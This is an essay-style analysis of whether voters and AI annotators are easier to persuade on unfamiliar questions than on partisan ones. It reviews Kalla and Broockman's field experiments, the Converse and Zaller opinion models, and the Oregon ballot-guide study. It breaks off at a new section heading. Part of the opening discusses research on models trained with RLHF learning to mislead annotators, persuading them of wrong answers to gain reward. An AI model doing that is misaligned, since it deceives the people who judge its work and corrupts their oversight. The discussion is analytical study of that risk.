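# Are People Easier to Persuade on Unfamiliar Questions than on Partisan Ones? Evidence from Voters and AI Annotators

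## Why the question asked may matter

Political scientists have asked since the 1940s how far election campaigns change people's votes. They now usually measure this with randomized experiments, in which they send a message to randomly chosen people and compare their later opinions or votes with those of people who received nothing. The average difference, normally given in percentage points, is the persuasion effect. In a field experiment, the message reaches people in ordinary life, as a leaflet or a knock on the door, and they may ignore it. In a survey experiment, the message is part of a questionnaire, so people have to look at it, and they usually answer straight afterwards. Field experiments in American general elections, where a Democrat typically runs against a Republican, have mostly found persuasion effects near zero, a finding researchers call "minimal effects".

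The finding now turns up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluent argument at almost no cost, and the companies that build them train them partly on human approval. An optimist can use the election evidence to play down the danger in both facts. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Campaigns barely move votes, although they spend billions of dollars trying.
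2. People are therefore hard to persuade.
3. An AI trained on human approval therefore gains little by being persuasive.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) estimates that such contact has an average persuasive effect of zero. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes this estimate and generalizes from it, concluding that mass persuasion is inherently difficult and that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. The essay also cites a study in which 1.7 million American voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with very little effect, and a review of consumer advertising in which spending 1 percent more raised sales by only about 0.1 percent. Bocconi University publicized research suggesting that language models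 may be close to the limit of how persuasive a single political message can be.

These arguments are about voters, and extending them to people who rate AI outputs for a living is a further step. It is easy to assume that one well-written paragraph should not sway a rater if 754 ads cannot sway a voter.

### Annotators and reward models

Companies that build language models pay people, called annotators, to judge what the models produce. In the most common task, an annotator reads a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. In other tasks, the annotator scores a single answer. Training requires far more judgments than people could supply, so developers use the annotators' choices to build a second model, called the reward model, that predicts what annotators would prefer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes this as a way to reduce the amount of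 human input needed. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula. If the reward model scores answer A at r(A) and answer B at r(B), then

probability that an annotator prefers A = σ(r(A) − r(B))

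where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance for each answer, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent.

This formula treats an answer that wins because it is right the same as one that wins because it is well argued. Suppose two answers are equally correct and the more persuasive wording wins 55 comparisons in 100. By the formula, a well-fitted reward model scores that wording about 0.2 points higher. The difference is small, but it applies to every answer the language model gives during training, so training favors the persuasive wording wherever nothing else outweighs it. This leaves a gap in the optimist's reasoning. Even if people are hard to persuade, that would only limit an AI's gain from persuasion, not eliminate it.

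*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) raises the corresponding worry that a model pursuing reward could learn to convince people it is correct when it is wrong. Its experimental evidence is disputed. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a critique, points out that in the question-answering experiment the researchers had cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable from the text, so the model could not learn to answer them correctly. When the critics fixed this and other faults, training made the model more accurate instead. How much a model gains from persuasion therefore depends partly on whether it can earn approval by being right, and partly on how easily annotators are persuaded.

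### The objection

A general election is an unusual kind of question because most voters lean toward a party before the campaign begins, the ballot shows which candidate belongs to it, and by election day voters have heard from both sides for weeks. By contrast, an annotator may have to decide which of two answers correctly explains why a database query runs slowly. No party has a position on that question, and the annotator may never have thought about it or heard any argument about it except those in the two answers.

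If those features of elections explain why votes rarely change, then the finding that campaigns barely move votes doesn't show that people are hard to persuade in general, because it comes from the setting where persuasion is least likely to work. Kalla and Broockman themselves limit their claim to general elections. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, which is among the most doubtful about AI persuasion and advises readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems, also says that AI content could have a stronger impact where few other messages circulate, though it sees no clear reason why such content would have more effect than material written by people.

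The objection is only a possibility so far. Supporting it requires an account of how people form answers to questions they have hardly considered, which political scientists have debated for sixty years.

### Answers without settled opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed three interviews, about two years apart, in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions. On a typical question, roughly thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered at random. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers from two years earlier should have predicted their current ones better than their answers from four years earlier, but both predicted them equally well. Converse inferred that, on a given question, a minority of the public has firm opinions and the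 rest answer more or less at random. This model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about whether government or private business should provide housing and electricity, and less closely on the others.

Two details in his data bear on the objection. Party loyalty was far steadier than any opinion about policy. People who had brought up a subject unprompted also gave much steadier answers about it than everyone else did, which suggests that the instability came from lack of interest or information rather than badly written questions.

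*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a reply from 1974, rejected the claim that only 20 to 30 percent of the public had true attitudes. It argued, among other things, that a person can hold an attitude and still answer differently on different days. Other critics argued that almost everyone has a stable underlying opinion, but that vague survey questions measure it badly. If people do hold firm opinions despite their changing answers, they may not be easy to persuade on unfamiliar questions.

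Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, took a position between these views. They began with evidence of similar instability. On questions about relations with Russia and about government services, only about half the respondents gave the same answer after six months, compared with the roughly 30 percent expected by chance. But they doubted that the rest had no thoughts on the matter. They argued that people hold a mix of considerations, meaning reasons for favoring one side of an issue over the other. When asked a question, people recall a few of these, mostly ones they have thought about recently, and answer with a rough average.

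One of their respondents, a teacher, told an interviewer in May that the government should spend more because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. On this theory, a different consideration had come to mind, but the teacher's beliefs had stayed the same. The theory also explains why an earlier question can change a later answer. In a Cold War survey, 37 percent of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States, but 73 percent would if the interviewer had first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

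To test the idea, Zaller and Feldman had interviewers ask several hundred people to say what came to mind as they considered three policy questions. When the interviewers prompted people to stop and think before answering, about three-quarters showed some sign of conflict, such as offering reasons on both sides. The balance of people's remarks also correlated with their answers, at about 0.4 when the remarks came before the answer and 0.7 or more when they came after. The higher figure may be inflated, because people who have just answered may produce reasons to match. Zaller and Feldman do not treat the correlations as proof that the thoughts caused the answers.

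Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same instability among annotators in two collections of ratings on 100-point scales, PRISM and PluriHarms. When the same person scored two near-duplicate exchanges with a chatbot in PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points about 20 percent of the time. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17 percent of the ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

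But unstable answers don't show that people are easy to persuade, since someone who answers at random may keep doing so after hearing an argument. The greeting is also a poor stand-in for a technical answer because there is little in it to have a view about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Technical answers don't fit neatly into their categories, because one answer may be clearly better but an annotator may not be able to tell.

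### The averaging model

Zaller and Feldman's idea leads to a simple calculation. Let a person hold n considerations on a question, each with a value from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly in favor), and let their mean be y. That mean is the person's opinion. A message now adds m further considerations, each with value s. The new mean is (ny + ms)/(n + m), and subtracting the old one gives the change:

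shift in opinion = m/(n + m) × (s − y)

Suppose a person starts in the exact middle (y = 50) and receives a message that adds two considerations entirely in favor (m = 2, s = 100). If the person already held four considerations, their opinion shifts by 2/6 of 50, or 16.7 points. If they already held forty, it shifts by 2/42 of 50, or 2.4 points. The same message produces a shift seven times as large in the person with fewer prior considerations.

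The contrast between four and forty is only an illustration, and real differences may be much smaller. In Zaller and Feldman's theory, the number of considerations that come to mind matters, not the number stored in memory. When they counted people's remarks about government services, the least politically aware group averaged 2.3 and the most aware 4.7. With those counts, the formula gives shifts of about 23 and 15 points. On these figures, knowledge still makes a difference, but one far smaller than sevenfold. The counts probably understate the gap somewhat, because coders recorded at most four remarks for each prompt.

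The formula also has a longer history in psychology. Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, use a version that gives the prior belief and the message each a weight instead of a count. The prior belief's weight represents how strong or certain it is, and the message's weight represents qualities such as how informative or credible it seems. This version is more flexible because a single consideration can outweigh ten others.

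The simple formula implies that a more extreme message always moves people further, because s − y grows. The experiment by Huang and colleagues, with 448 participants, also suggests a limit to this. The best supported of the four models they compared was one in which people discount a message that seems very far from their own view, so past some point a bolder claim persuades less. If such discounting halved the weight of the message in the worked example, the shifts would fall to 10 points for the person with four considerations and 1.2 for the person with forty, so the less informed person would still move much further.

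### Taking the message in

The averaging model assumes that a person has already taken in the message. Often they haven't, which works against the effect the model predicts. Chaiken (1980) credits William McGuire with dividing persuasion into reception (paying attention to a message and understanding it) and yielding (accepting it). The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received.

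People who know more about a subject are more likely to notice and understand a message about it, and less likely to accept one that conflicts with their views. With invented probabilities:

| Knowledge of the subject | Chance of taking the message in | Chance of accepting it | Chance of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Some | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| A great deal | 90% | 10% | 9% |

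People with moderate knowledge are the most likely to change their minds. Those who know very little are as hard to persuade as experts because they don't take in the message. If everyone had to read and understand it, the chance of changing would be 80 percent for people who know very little, 50 percent for those in the middle, and 10 percent for experts.

An annotator is paid to read the answer, so is closer to that second situation, at least in attention. But an annotator who reads every line of a proof without understanding it has not received the argument, and on this reasoning the argument should have little effect. Chaiken, however, studied persuasion through simple rules of thumb, which require much less understanding. An annotator who can't follow the proof can still notice that one answer is longer and sounds more certain.

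Zaller set out the Receive-Accept-Sample model in a 1992 book, and *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) explains how it works in politics. Whether people receive a message depends mainly on how closely they follow politics and how intense the message is. Whether they accept it depends on whether it fits their existing values and loyalties, but only if they know enough to see the connection. A voter who does not realize that a proposal comes from the opposing party has no partisan reason to resist it. When asked a question, people answer from the accepted considerations that come to mind most easily.

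Dobrzynska and Blais then tested the model on an issue that was both new and technical, the free trade agreement with the United States that dominated Canada's 1988 election. Interviewers had surveyed 3,609 voters over the 47 days of the campaign. Reception rose with political awareness, as the model predicted. Among the most aware third of voters, 65 percent knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30 percent of the least aware third. But acceptance did not fit the model's prediction. Among voters who knew the parties' positions, opinion on the agreement strongly followed existing loyalties and values, but no more strongly for the most aware than for the least. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a hard-fought campaign anyone who hears the party messages can connect them to their own leanings. They acknowledge that this is one case, and that the theory's predictions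 depend on how familiar and intense one judges an issue to be. Still, people who know little may not be easy to persuade, since knowing where the parties stood seems to have been enough for these voters to apply their existing loyalties and values.

Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, holds that the core model of his earlier book remains sound but that the book overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. These are the issue positions people state in surveys after taking a lead from politicians. He cites evidence that voters adopt their party's positions and then give them little weight when they vote. He also thinks the book understated the importance of opinions that politicians cannot easily shape and that polls may miss. A large effect on what people tell an interviewer may therefore be weak evidence of what they will do. The gap between what people say and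 what they do is narrower for annotators, because the stated judgment is what the developer collects.

### Three explanations for the zero

Kalla and Broockman attribute minimal persuasive effects to three conditions of a general election. They argue that by election day, voters have already absorbed whatever information they care to keep, most can decide how to vote from the party label, and messages from both sides have made every relevant consideration salient. These conditions occur together in a general election, so the zero effect alone is not enough to identify which of them produces it. An annotator may lack one condition but not the others, so predictions for annotators differ depending on which condition is responsible.

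If prior knowledge is what makes people hard to persuade, then voters in the averaging model keep their views because they already know a lot (n is large). Annotators should be hard to persuade on subjects they know well and easy to persuade on subjects they know slightly, so the same person would vary from task to task. On subjects they cannot follow at all, arguments should have less effect, and surface features might influence them more. Hiring specialists would then be an effective remedy.

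The party label could instead explain the zero by itself. A party cue, meaning information about which party backs a candidate or policy, lets people choose without weighing arguments, so it can keep someone's choice stable even if they know almost nothing else. Suppose, in the weighted version of the model, that the person with four considerations averaging 50 also receives a party cue that points to 0 and weighs as much as twenty considerations (again an invented figure). Their opinion drops to 8.3. The favorable message from before now raises it by 7 points, to 15.4, and their vote doesn't change. If this is the main reason votes do not move, annotators should be hard to persuade about answers on abortion or taxes, where their party has a position, and easier to persuade about answers on databases. Expertise would matter less than whether people have a cue, and a written instruction about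 which kind of answer to prefer might serve as one.

The remaining explanation is that voters have already heard the arguments. Kalla and Broockman point out that the two campaigns canceling each other out cannot account for their result. Randomization gives the message to only one group, while the opponent's replies reach both, so any effect of the message should still show up as a difference between the groups. The averaging model leads to the same conclusion. If the person with four considerations first hears an opposing message that adds two at value 0, opinion falls to 33.3. The favorable message then brings it back to 50, a shift of 16.7 points, the same as before.

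Saturation reduces the effect. Part of it is pretreatment, meaning that people met the same arguments before the experiment began. A first favorable message moves the person from 50 to 66.7. A second one with two new reasons adds only 8.3 points, and one that repeats reasons the person already has in mind adds nothing. Competing messages can also weaken a framing effect, a change of opinion that comes from stressing one aspect of an issue over others. Once both sides have brought every aspect to mind, stressing one of them again has little effect.

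If this account is right, annotators should be most open to an argument when it is new to them and they see nothing that contradicts it. Seeing two answers that disagree gives them some opposition, which they don't get when both answers make the same mistake. Showing annotators a rebuttal should help even when they know little and have no party to follow, because it pulls their final judgment back toward the middle whether or not it makes the original argument less effective.

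Separating these explanations requires cases in which the conditions don't all occur together. A heavily advertised ballot measure, a law put directly to voters, has no party label on the ballot but plenty of argument on both sides. A survey experiment can include or omit a party's name when describing a policy nobody has heard of. With a new technology, there may be no party positions, no earlier messages and very little public knowledge. If none of these conditions matters much, effects in survey experiments should be about the same size for an obscure technical policy as for a familiar partisan one.

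## Candidates and ballot measures in American field experiments

The collection of studies behind the estimate of zero includes some of the cases needed to separate these explanations. Besides general elections, Kalla and Broockman gathered experiments on ballot measures and on primaries, where candidates of the same party compete for its nomination. Party labels don't help voters choose in either. If these labels are what stops campaigns from changing votes, campaigns should persuade more people in primaries and on ballot measures.

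To find the experiments, the researchers emailed a preliminary list to several mailing lists for researchers and asked most of those whose studies were on it what was missing. They accepted randomized experiments and some designs that imitate randomization, but left out studies with no control group. The search turned up 40 experiments, and they added nine of their own. They also heard of at least five others that had found no effect and had not been written up, so the available studies may slightly overstate the effects.

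They converted each result into percentage points of the vote. Where they could, they also adjusted for people the campaign had failed to reach. If a canvass raises support by 2 points among everyone on its list, but canvassers speak to only half of them, the adjusted effect is 4 points. Estimates for canvassing therefore usually apply to people who answered the door, while those for mail usually apply to everyone on the mailing list.

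### Predictions and pooled results

Kalla and Broockman based their predictions on whether voters have a party cue and whether the election is near, by which time the media have usually aired both sides. The table compares these predictions with the average effects in their 2017 manuscript. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, which are roughly the true effects compatible with the data.

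| Contest | Party cue | Timing | Prediction | Average effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General election | Yes | Contact in the last two months | None | 0.13 (−0.29 to 0.55) |
| General election | Yes | Earlier contact, measured at once | Some | 2.13 (−0.20 to 4.45) |
| General election | Yes | Earlier contact, measured later | Faded | −0.59 (−2.52 to 1.35) |
| Primary | No | Near the election | Some | 4.51 (−1.40 to 10.42) |
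| Ballot measure | No | Near the election | Some | 3.23 (1.44 to 5.03) |

In the published article, the first result is that campaign contact persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. These rates correspond to roughly 0.13 and 0.55 percentage points.

That average depends heavily on a single experiment. Weighting the 29 printed estimates by their precision gives 0.13 again, but about 72 percent of the weight falls on one mailing for a member of Congress whose opponent barely campaigned. Without that mailing, the average is 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2. This estimate is still small, but the interval includes an effect of one persuaded voter in a hundred.

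The evidence on primaries is weaker than the article suggests. Kalla and Broockman report clear, significant effects in both primaries and ballot measures, but the interval for the average effect in primaries includes zero. That average comes from seven estimates in five studies, ranging from 0.4 points for automated phone calls to 42.3 points for a candidate knocking on doors in person. Three of the seven estimates have intervals that exclude zero, so campaigns probably can move votes in primaries, but the size of the average effect is uncertain.

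They also call the immediate effects of early contact in general elections clearly positive, although the interval around that average includes zero too. It excludes zero only when they drop a Texas experiment that supplied seven of the eleven estimates. Without Texas, the average rises to 3.16 points (1.34 to 4.99). They treat Texas as an exception mainly because its results differ from the others, so the higher average deserves less trust.

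### Nine new experiments

Few of the earlier studies had measured the effect of personal contact precisely. The eight that did so near a general election found an average effect of −2 points (standard error 1.7). Kalla and Broockman therefore advised Working America, a canvassing organization, on nine studies in 2015 and 2016. In the randomized studies, Working America first enrolled voters in an online survey covering dozens of topics. Canvassers then gave each voter who came to the door either a political message or a placebo script, and the organization later surveyed both groups again.

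Because a canvasser had spoken to each voter face to face, this design addresses the possibility that voters never took in the message, but it doesn't show that they remembered it. Kalla and Broockman report an Election Day survey in which only 38 percent of the people Working America had canvassed recalled any in-person contact from a campaign, compared with 24 percent of everyone else.

The randomized experiments measured in the last two months of the 2016 campaign had an average effect of about −0.25 points, with a standard error of 1. Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain this result, because the same organization had raised support for its candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 points, measured a week later. Just before that election, the estimate was still 9 points, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

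Kalla and Broockman also used the new studies to argue against saturation, since most voters get no other visit at home. This rules out saturation by canvassers, but voters could still have heard the same arguments many times elsewhere. About 92 percent of people in the Election Day survey recalled campaign advertising on television, and a canvasser may well have repeated what they had already heard in the ads.

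Voters can still be persuaded when candidates have party labels. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its view, many of whom did not realize that the Republican incumbent often disagreed with them. Its mailing gave these people new information, on a subject they cared about, that conflicted with what they had assumed about a candidate, and it changed the vote among them by 3.9 points. Campaigns can rarely copy this method because most voters don't answer the surveys needed to find such people. Working America instead used early experiments to learn whom to visit. In *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman 2017), this approach gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting in one state's presidential race.

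### Early effects that fade

Four studies measured persuasion in a general election more than once. The figures below are the effects in points that Kalla and Broockman report.

| Contest and contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| State senate races, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor of Texas, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
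| US senator from Ohio, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Every effect in the first column of figures is distinguishable from zero, and none of the others is.

These results suggest that the party label doesn't fully explain the zero effect. Working America's script named each candidate's party, so Ohio voters heard the party label both in late August, when the canvassing worked, and in October, when it didn't. By October, voters had also heard far more of the campaign. Kalla and Broockman conclude that early messages bring certain considerations to mind until the campaign brings up the rest.

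Competing messages can't fully explain the fading. The Texas television experiment ran in January, nearly ten months before the vote, and its effect was gone within a week. Forgetting fits this result better, since in Zaller and Feldman's theory people answer mostly from recent thoughts. Such fading would do little to protect a company that collects annotators' judgments, because annotators usually judge an answer while it is still in front of them.

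Early contact does not always work either. Working America also canvassed Ohio voters about the Senate race in late May and June, and the immediate effect was about half a point, well within what chance could produce. The August canvassers discussed both the Senate and presidential races in the same conversations, and the immediate effect was 5.9 points for the Senate race but only about half a point for the presidential race. One plausible reason is that voters already knew much more about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump than about the Senate candidates. Broockman and Kalla later tested this directly in *Voters Can Be Persuaded to Switch Candidate Support With New Info* and found voters easier to persuade about candidates they knew less well.

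All the experiments on primaries and ballot measures took place fairly close to the vote, so nobody knows how quickly persuasion fades when voters have no party label to guide them.

### Races with and without a party label

Comparing all primaries with all general elections mixes different campaigns, years and kinds of contact. Two mail experiments by the political scientist Alan Gerber are easier to compare. Each randomized wards, used official vote counts and tested mail for a member of Congress who was expected to win easily. In the primary, the mail added an estimated 1.4 percentage points to the incumbent's share of the vote (0.6 to 2.2). In the general election, the estimated effect was zero (−0.5 to 0.5). Kalla and Broockman list the two results separately. If the experiments are independent, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

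The general-election mailing in this pair dominates the pooled estimate of zero. The challenger hardly campaigned, so voters had not spent weeks hearing from both sides, yet the mail still didn't work. This supports the party label, rather than competing messages, as the explanation for the lack of persuasion. It also makes the pooled estimate a poor guide to the effect of two-sided argument by itself.

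Working America's North Carolina experiment allows a comparison of two races among the same voters. At the end of each conversation, canvassers left leaflets about the race for governor, which had party labels on the ballot, and a state Supreme Court race, which did not. Kalla and Broockman estimate effects of about 4 points for governor and 9 for the court. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the difference could be chance. Voters also presumably knew less about the judges than about the governor, so the gap could be due to prior knowledge rather than party labels. And because people often answered the survey at home, some may have had the leaflet in front of them.

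### The ballot-measure estimates

The ballot-measure average of 3.23 points combines 23 estimates from only five experiments, which differed greatly in method.

| Experiment | Subjects | Contact | Effects in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2011 | Collective bargaining | Canvassing | 6.5 |
| Colorado, 2008 | Five measures, including fetal personhood and affirmative action | Up to four visits and two phone calls | 3.0 to 6.3 |
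| Oregon, 2008 | Twelve measures | Mailed voting guide | −0.25 to 2.8 |
| Los Angeles, 2004 | Criminal sentencing and health insurance, each with a positive and a negative message | Canvassing | −0.2 to 23.8 |
| A city vote, 2003 | Sales tax for public transport | Canvassing | 2.3 |

Fourteen of the 23 intervals exclude zero. The Los Angeles estimates are too imprecise to be useful; the largest, 23.8, has an interval from −4 to 51. The test printed under the ballot-measure chart is identical to the one for primaries, apparently because of a copying error, so the manuscript gives no usable test of whether effects differ between measures.

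Among the estimates precise enough to exclude zero, the largest were for collective bargaining (6.5 points), fetal personhood (6.3) and affirmative action (4.2), all subjects that people argue about fiercely. (Colorado's personhood amendment would have legally defined a fertilized egg as a person.) If people were persuadable on ballot measures mainly because the questions were obscure, these effects should have been among the smallest. One possible explanation is that people are persuadable on ballot measures because there is no party label, and that obscurity matters little.

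The ranking is unreliable, partly because the Colorado figures describe only the 57 percent of targets whom the campaign reached, while the Oregon figures describe whole precincts. Before adjusting for the share reached, Kalla and Broockman's Colorado effects average 2.4 points, compared with 2.3 for the ten Oregon measures that had real campaigns. Repeated visits about personhood and affirmative action thus had about the same effect on precincts as a mailed guide to lottery funds and building permits.

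The published Colorado effects may also be double the true ones. Kalla and Broockman calculated them from counts of "no" votes, which imply that only 9.4 percent of voters in the control precincts opposed the affirmative action amendment. But Vote Smart lists that amendment as failed, and it lost by only 2 points, so about half of the state's voters must have opposed it. The same counts put opposition to the personhood amendment at 32 percent, although it lost by 46 points. The counts were probably margins ("no" votes minus "yes" votes). If so, the true effects are half as large, about 3.2 points for personhood and 2.1 for affirmative action, even among the people reached.

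Comparing measures within one experiment keeps the voters and the kind of contact the same. In Colorado, the estimated effect was 3.1 points larger for the personhood measure than for one on campaign donations, but the uncertainty is about as large as the difference. In Oregon, the estimated effects were nearly the same for heated and dry subjects: 2.7 points for limits on teaching in languages other than English, mandatory prison sentences and lottery money, and 2.8 points for rules on political funds.

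That leaves the Ohio referendum, where the estimated effect was large and reasonably precise (2.4 to 10.6). Working America also ran that canvass, which makes it a useful comparison with 2016. The pooled estimate from canvassing and phone experiments in the last two months of general elections, including Working America's own, is 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66). Chance does not easily explain the difference. The difference would be smaller if the referendum were compared only with Working America's late canvassing in Ohio in 2016, after the organization had learned whom to target. A less rigorous analysis, which compared changes over time rather than randomized groups, estimated the effect of that late canvassing at 2.75 points for president and −0.8 for senator.

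The referendum experiment suggests that people can be persuaded on a subject they have already heard a lot about. But it is only one experiment, and voters had a party cue even without a party label. A Republican governor and legislature had enacted the law that the referendum would repeal, so anyone who followed the news could tell which side each party was on.

None of the five experiments directly measured how much voters knew about each question. Calling a subject heated or obscure is an outsider's judgment and may be a poor one. A voter can have strong feelings about crime without knowing what a particular sentencing measure would do. On the present evidence, campaigns move votes more on ballot measures than in general elections, with no visible difference between heated and obscure subjects.

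This is compatible with campaigns achieving little elsewhere. David Nickerson worked on the Colorado and Los Angeles experiments and Todd Rogers on the Oregon one. In *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue that large effects from presidential campaigning are very unlikely in real elections, partly because research often takes place when voters' party identities are not fully active.

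### The Oregon voting guide

More than half of the ballot-measure estimates come from one mailing, reported in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (Rogers and Middleton 2012). The researchers worked with Defend Oregon, a political committee that favored four of the twelve measures on the state's 2008 ballot and opposed the other eight. The committee mailed most households in the state a guide with its voting recommendations.

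Rogers and Middleton randomly assigned 500 precincts to receive the mailing and 200 to receive nothing. Four precincts could not be matched to election returns. The rest had 320,921 registered voters, about 18 percent of the state's electorate. The study measured outcomes with each precinct's official vote count, so the results don't depend on people answering a survey or reporting their votes honestly.

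Defend Oregon sent households different versions of the guide based on their predicted politics. About 51 percent of the targeted households got a moderate version designed to look especially even-handed. Another 31 percent got a conservative one, which discussed the measures in terms of government waste and taxes, and 14 percent got a progressive one that named well-known progressive partners. Some households with children also received a guide about education, and some younger voters got their own version.

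The effects below are on the margin, the percentage voting yes minus the percentage voting no. A person who switches from no to yes changes the margin by two votes, so the effect on either side's share of the vote is half as large. These are the estimates that adjust for how Democratic each precinct had been in earlier elections.

| Measure | Guide's advice | Statewide margin | Effect on margin |
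|---|---|---|---|
| 54: school board voting rules | Yes | 41.0 | 0.6 |
| 55: timing of redistricting | Yes | 48.9 | −0.4 |
| 56: property tax elections | Yes | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 57: longer sentences, addiction treatment | Yes | 21.7 | 4.2 |
| 58: limits on teaching in other languages | No | −12.2 | −4.9 |
| 59: income tax deduction | No | −25.9 | −4.2 |
| 60: teacher pay by performance | No | −21.9 | −3.3 |
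| 61: mandatory minimum sentences | No | −2.1 | −5.0 |
| 62: lottery money for fighting crime | No | −19.9 | −5.1 |
| 63: exemptions from building permits | No | −8.0 | −2.5 |
| 64: public resources and political funds | No | −1.0 | −5.1 |
| 65: nominations for partisan offices | No | −28.5 | −4.5 |

Votes moved the way the guide advised on ten of the twelve measures, though the estimate for building permits is weak. The effect on vote share is about 2 points. Kalla and Broockman's figures for most of these measures are slightly higher because they come from the later journal version.

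The two exceptions were probably the most obscure questions on the ballot, but the Oregon experiment was not a real test of persuasion on obscure questions. Only the progressive guide mentioned these two measures, so most households received no advice on them. If the guide had worked as well on them as on the other measures, but only among the 14 percent who received that version, the expected change in the margin would have been about half a point, which the experiment was not precise enough to detect. Both measures also faced little campaigning against them, and each won by more than 40 points.

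Rogers and Middleton conclude that measures 61 and 64 would have passed if the guide had not been mailed. Measure 61 lost by about 2 points and measure 64 by about 1, while the estimated effect on each was 5 points. The conclusion holds only if the guide also worked in the larger precincts that the experiment left out, though it could have worked less well there. Less than half of the estimated effect would have been enough to defeat measure 61, and about a fifth to defeat measure 64. Within the experiment, precinct size made no difference to the effect. The conclusion also depends on other campaigns behaving the same way if Defend Oregon had stayed out, which no experiment on one group's mail can test.

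Chance differences between the precincts are a smaller concern. The mailed guides were about ballot measures, but before adjustment, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate had a margin 4.2 points better in the precincts that received them. Adjusting for past voting reduces this difference to 2.8 points, and the equivalent figure for president falls to 0.2. The treated precincts were probably slightly more Democratic to begin with, so there is good reason to prefer the adjusted estimates.

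The guide had no clear effect on turnout. It also did not affect how many voters left a measure blank, except on measure 65, which slightly fewer left blank. Rogers and Middleton infer that the guide changed the votes of people who would have voted on these measures anyway. Most voters were apparently willing to answer without the guide, and a few in every hundred answered differently when they had it.

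### Argument or endorsement

Voters who receive a guide with both reasons and recommendations might weigh the reasons, as in the averaging model, and change their view of the measure. Or they might skip the reasons and copy the recommendation, much as they would follow a party label. If they copy it, the guide's success would show that voters without a cue will accept one from a stranger, but not that they are open to argument.

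Several features of the experiment suggest that voters copied the guide's recommendations rather than weighing its arguments. Voters faced twelve measures, some with dense legal wording, and the guide gave its advice compactly. Rogers and Middleton suggest that voters flooded with political messages may value compact advice if the source seems credible. Oregon also votes entirely by mail, so people could fill in the ballot at home with the guide beside it, without needing to understand or remember the advice. The effects are also fairly similar across measures. If voters had been judging each argument, the stronger ones should have produced visibly larger effects, although a competent writer might make equally good cases on every measure.

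Some details suggest otherwise. Only the progressive guide named its recognizable partners, so most households could not have been following an organization they already trusted. Defend Oregon also gave conservatives different reasons for the same votes, but this shows only what the campaigners believed would work. The precinct totals cannot show which version persuaded whom.

To separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the reasons, the experiment would have needed another group of precincts that received only the recommendations, and ideally one that received only the reasons. Without them, it is good evidence that an unfamiliar but neutral-looking source can change votes, but weak evidence that the source's arguments changed them. If voters were copying the recommendations, the nearest equivalent is an annotator who accepts an answer because it sounds authoritative.

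### Why studies of spending disagree

Before these experiments, researchers mostly judged ballot-measure campaigns by comparing spending with results. Rogers and Middleton describe three incompatible conclusions from that work. Some studies found that spending made no difference. Others found that it could defeat a measure but not pass one. A third group, including a study of television advertising in California from 2000 to 2004, found that spending helped both sides.

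Such comparisons cannot easily separate the effects of spending from the reasons groups spend. Supporters who fear defeat may raise more money, and a narrow loss will then look like proof that the money was wasted, even if the measure would have lost heavily without the campaign. Randomization avoids this problem because researchers assign precincts to get the message regardless of how close the race is.

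The Oregon results fit the third conclusion best. On the contested measures, the guide moved the margin by an average of 3.8 points when it recommended a yes vote and 4.3 when it recommended a no vote, though it recommended yes on only two of them. The results also contradict an earlier claim that groups with money but few grassroots supporters achieve little, since seven donors provided 80 percent of Defend Oregon's budget. Rogers and Middleton estimate that the mailing cost $1.84 for each vote it added to the margin on a measure. In the same year's Oregon Senate race, the mailing that told abortion-rights supporters about the incumbent's record cost about $40 per vote.

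## Survey experiments on issue importance and party cues

Field experiments depend on which campaigns happen to take place, so researchers can rarely use them to compare two questions that differ in only one respect. In a survey experiment, researchers can present the same kind of argument on two different issues, or keep the issue and the arguments fixed and change only what people learn about the parties. But survey experiments are less realistic, so a large effect in a questionnaire may not mean a large effect in a campaign.

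### Elderly care and international trade

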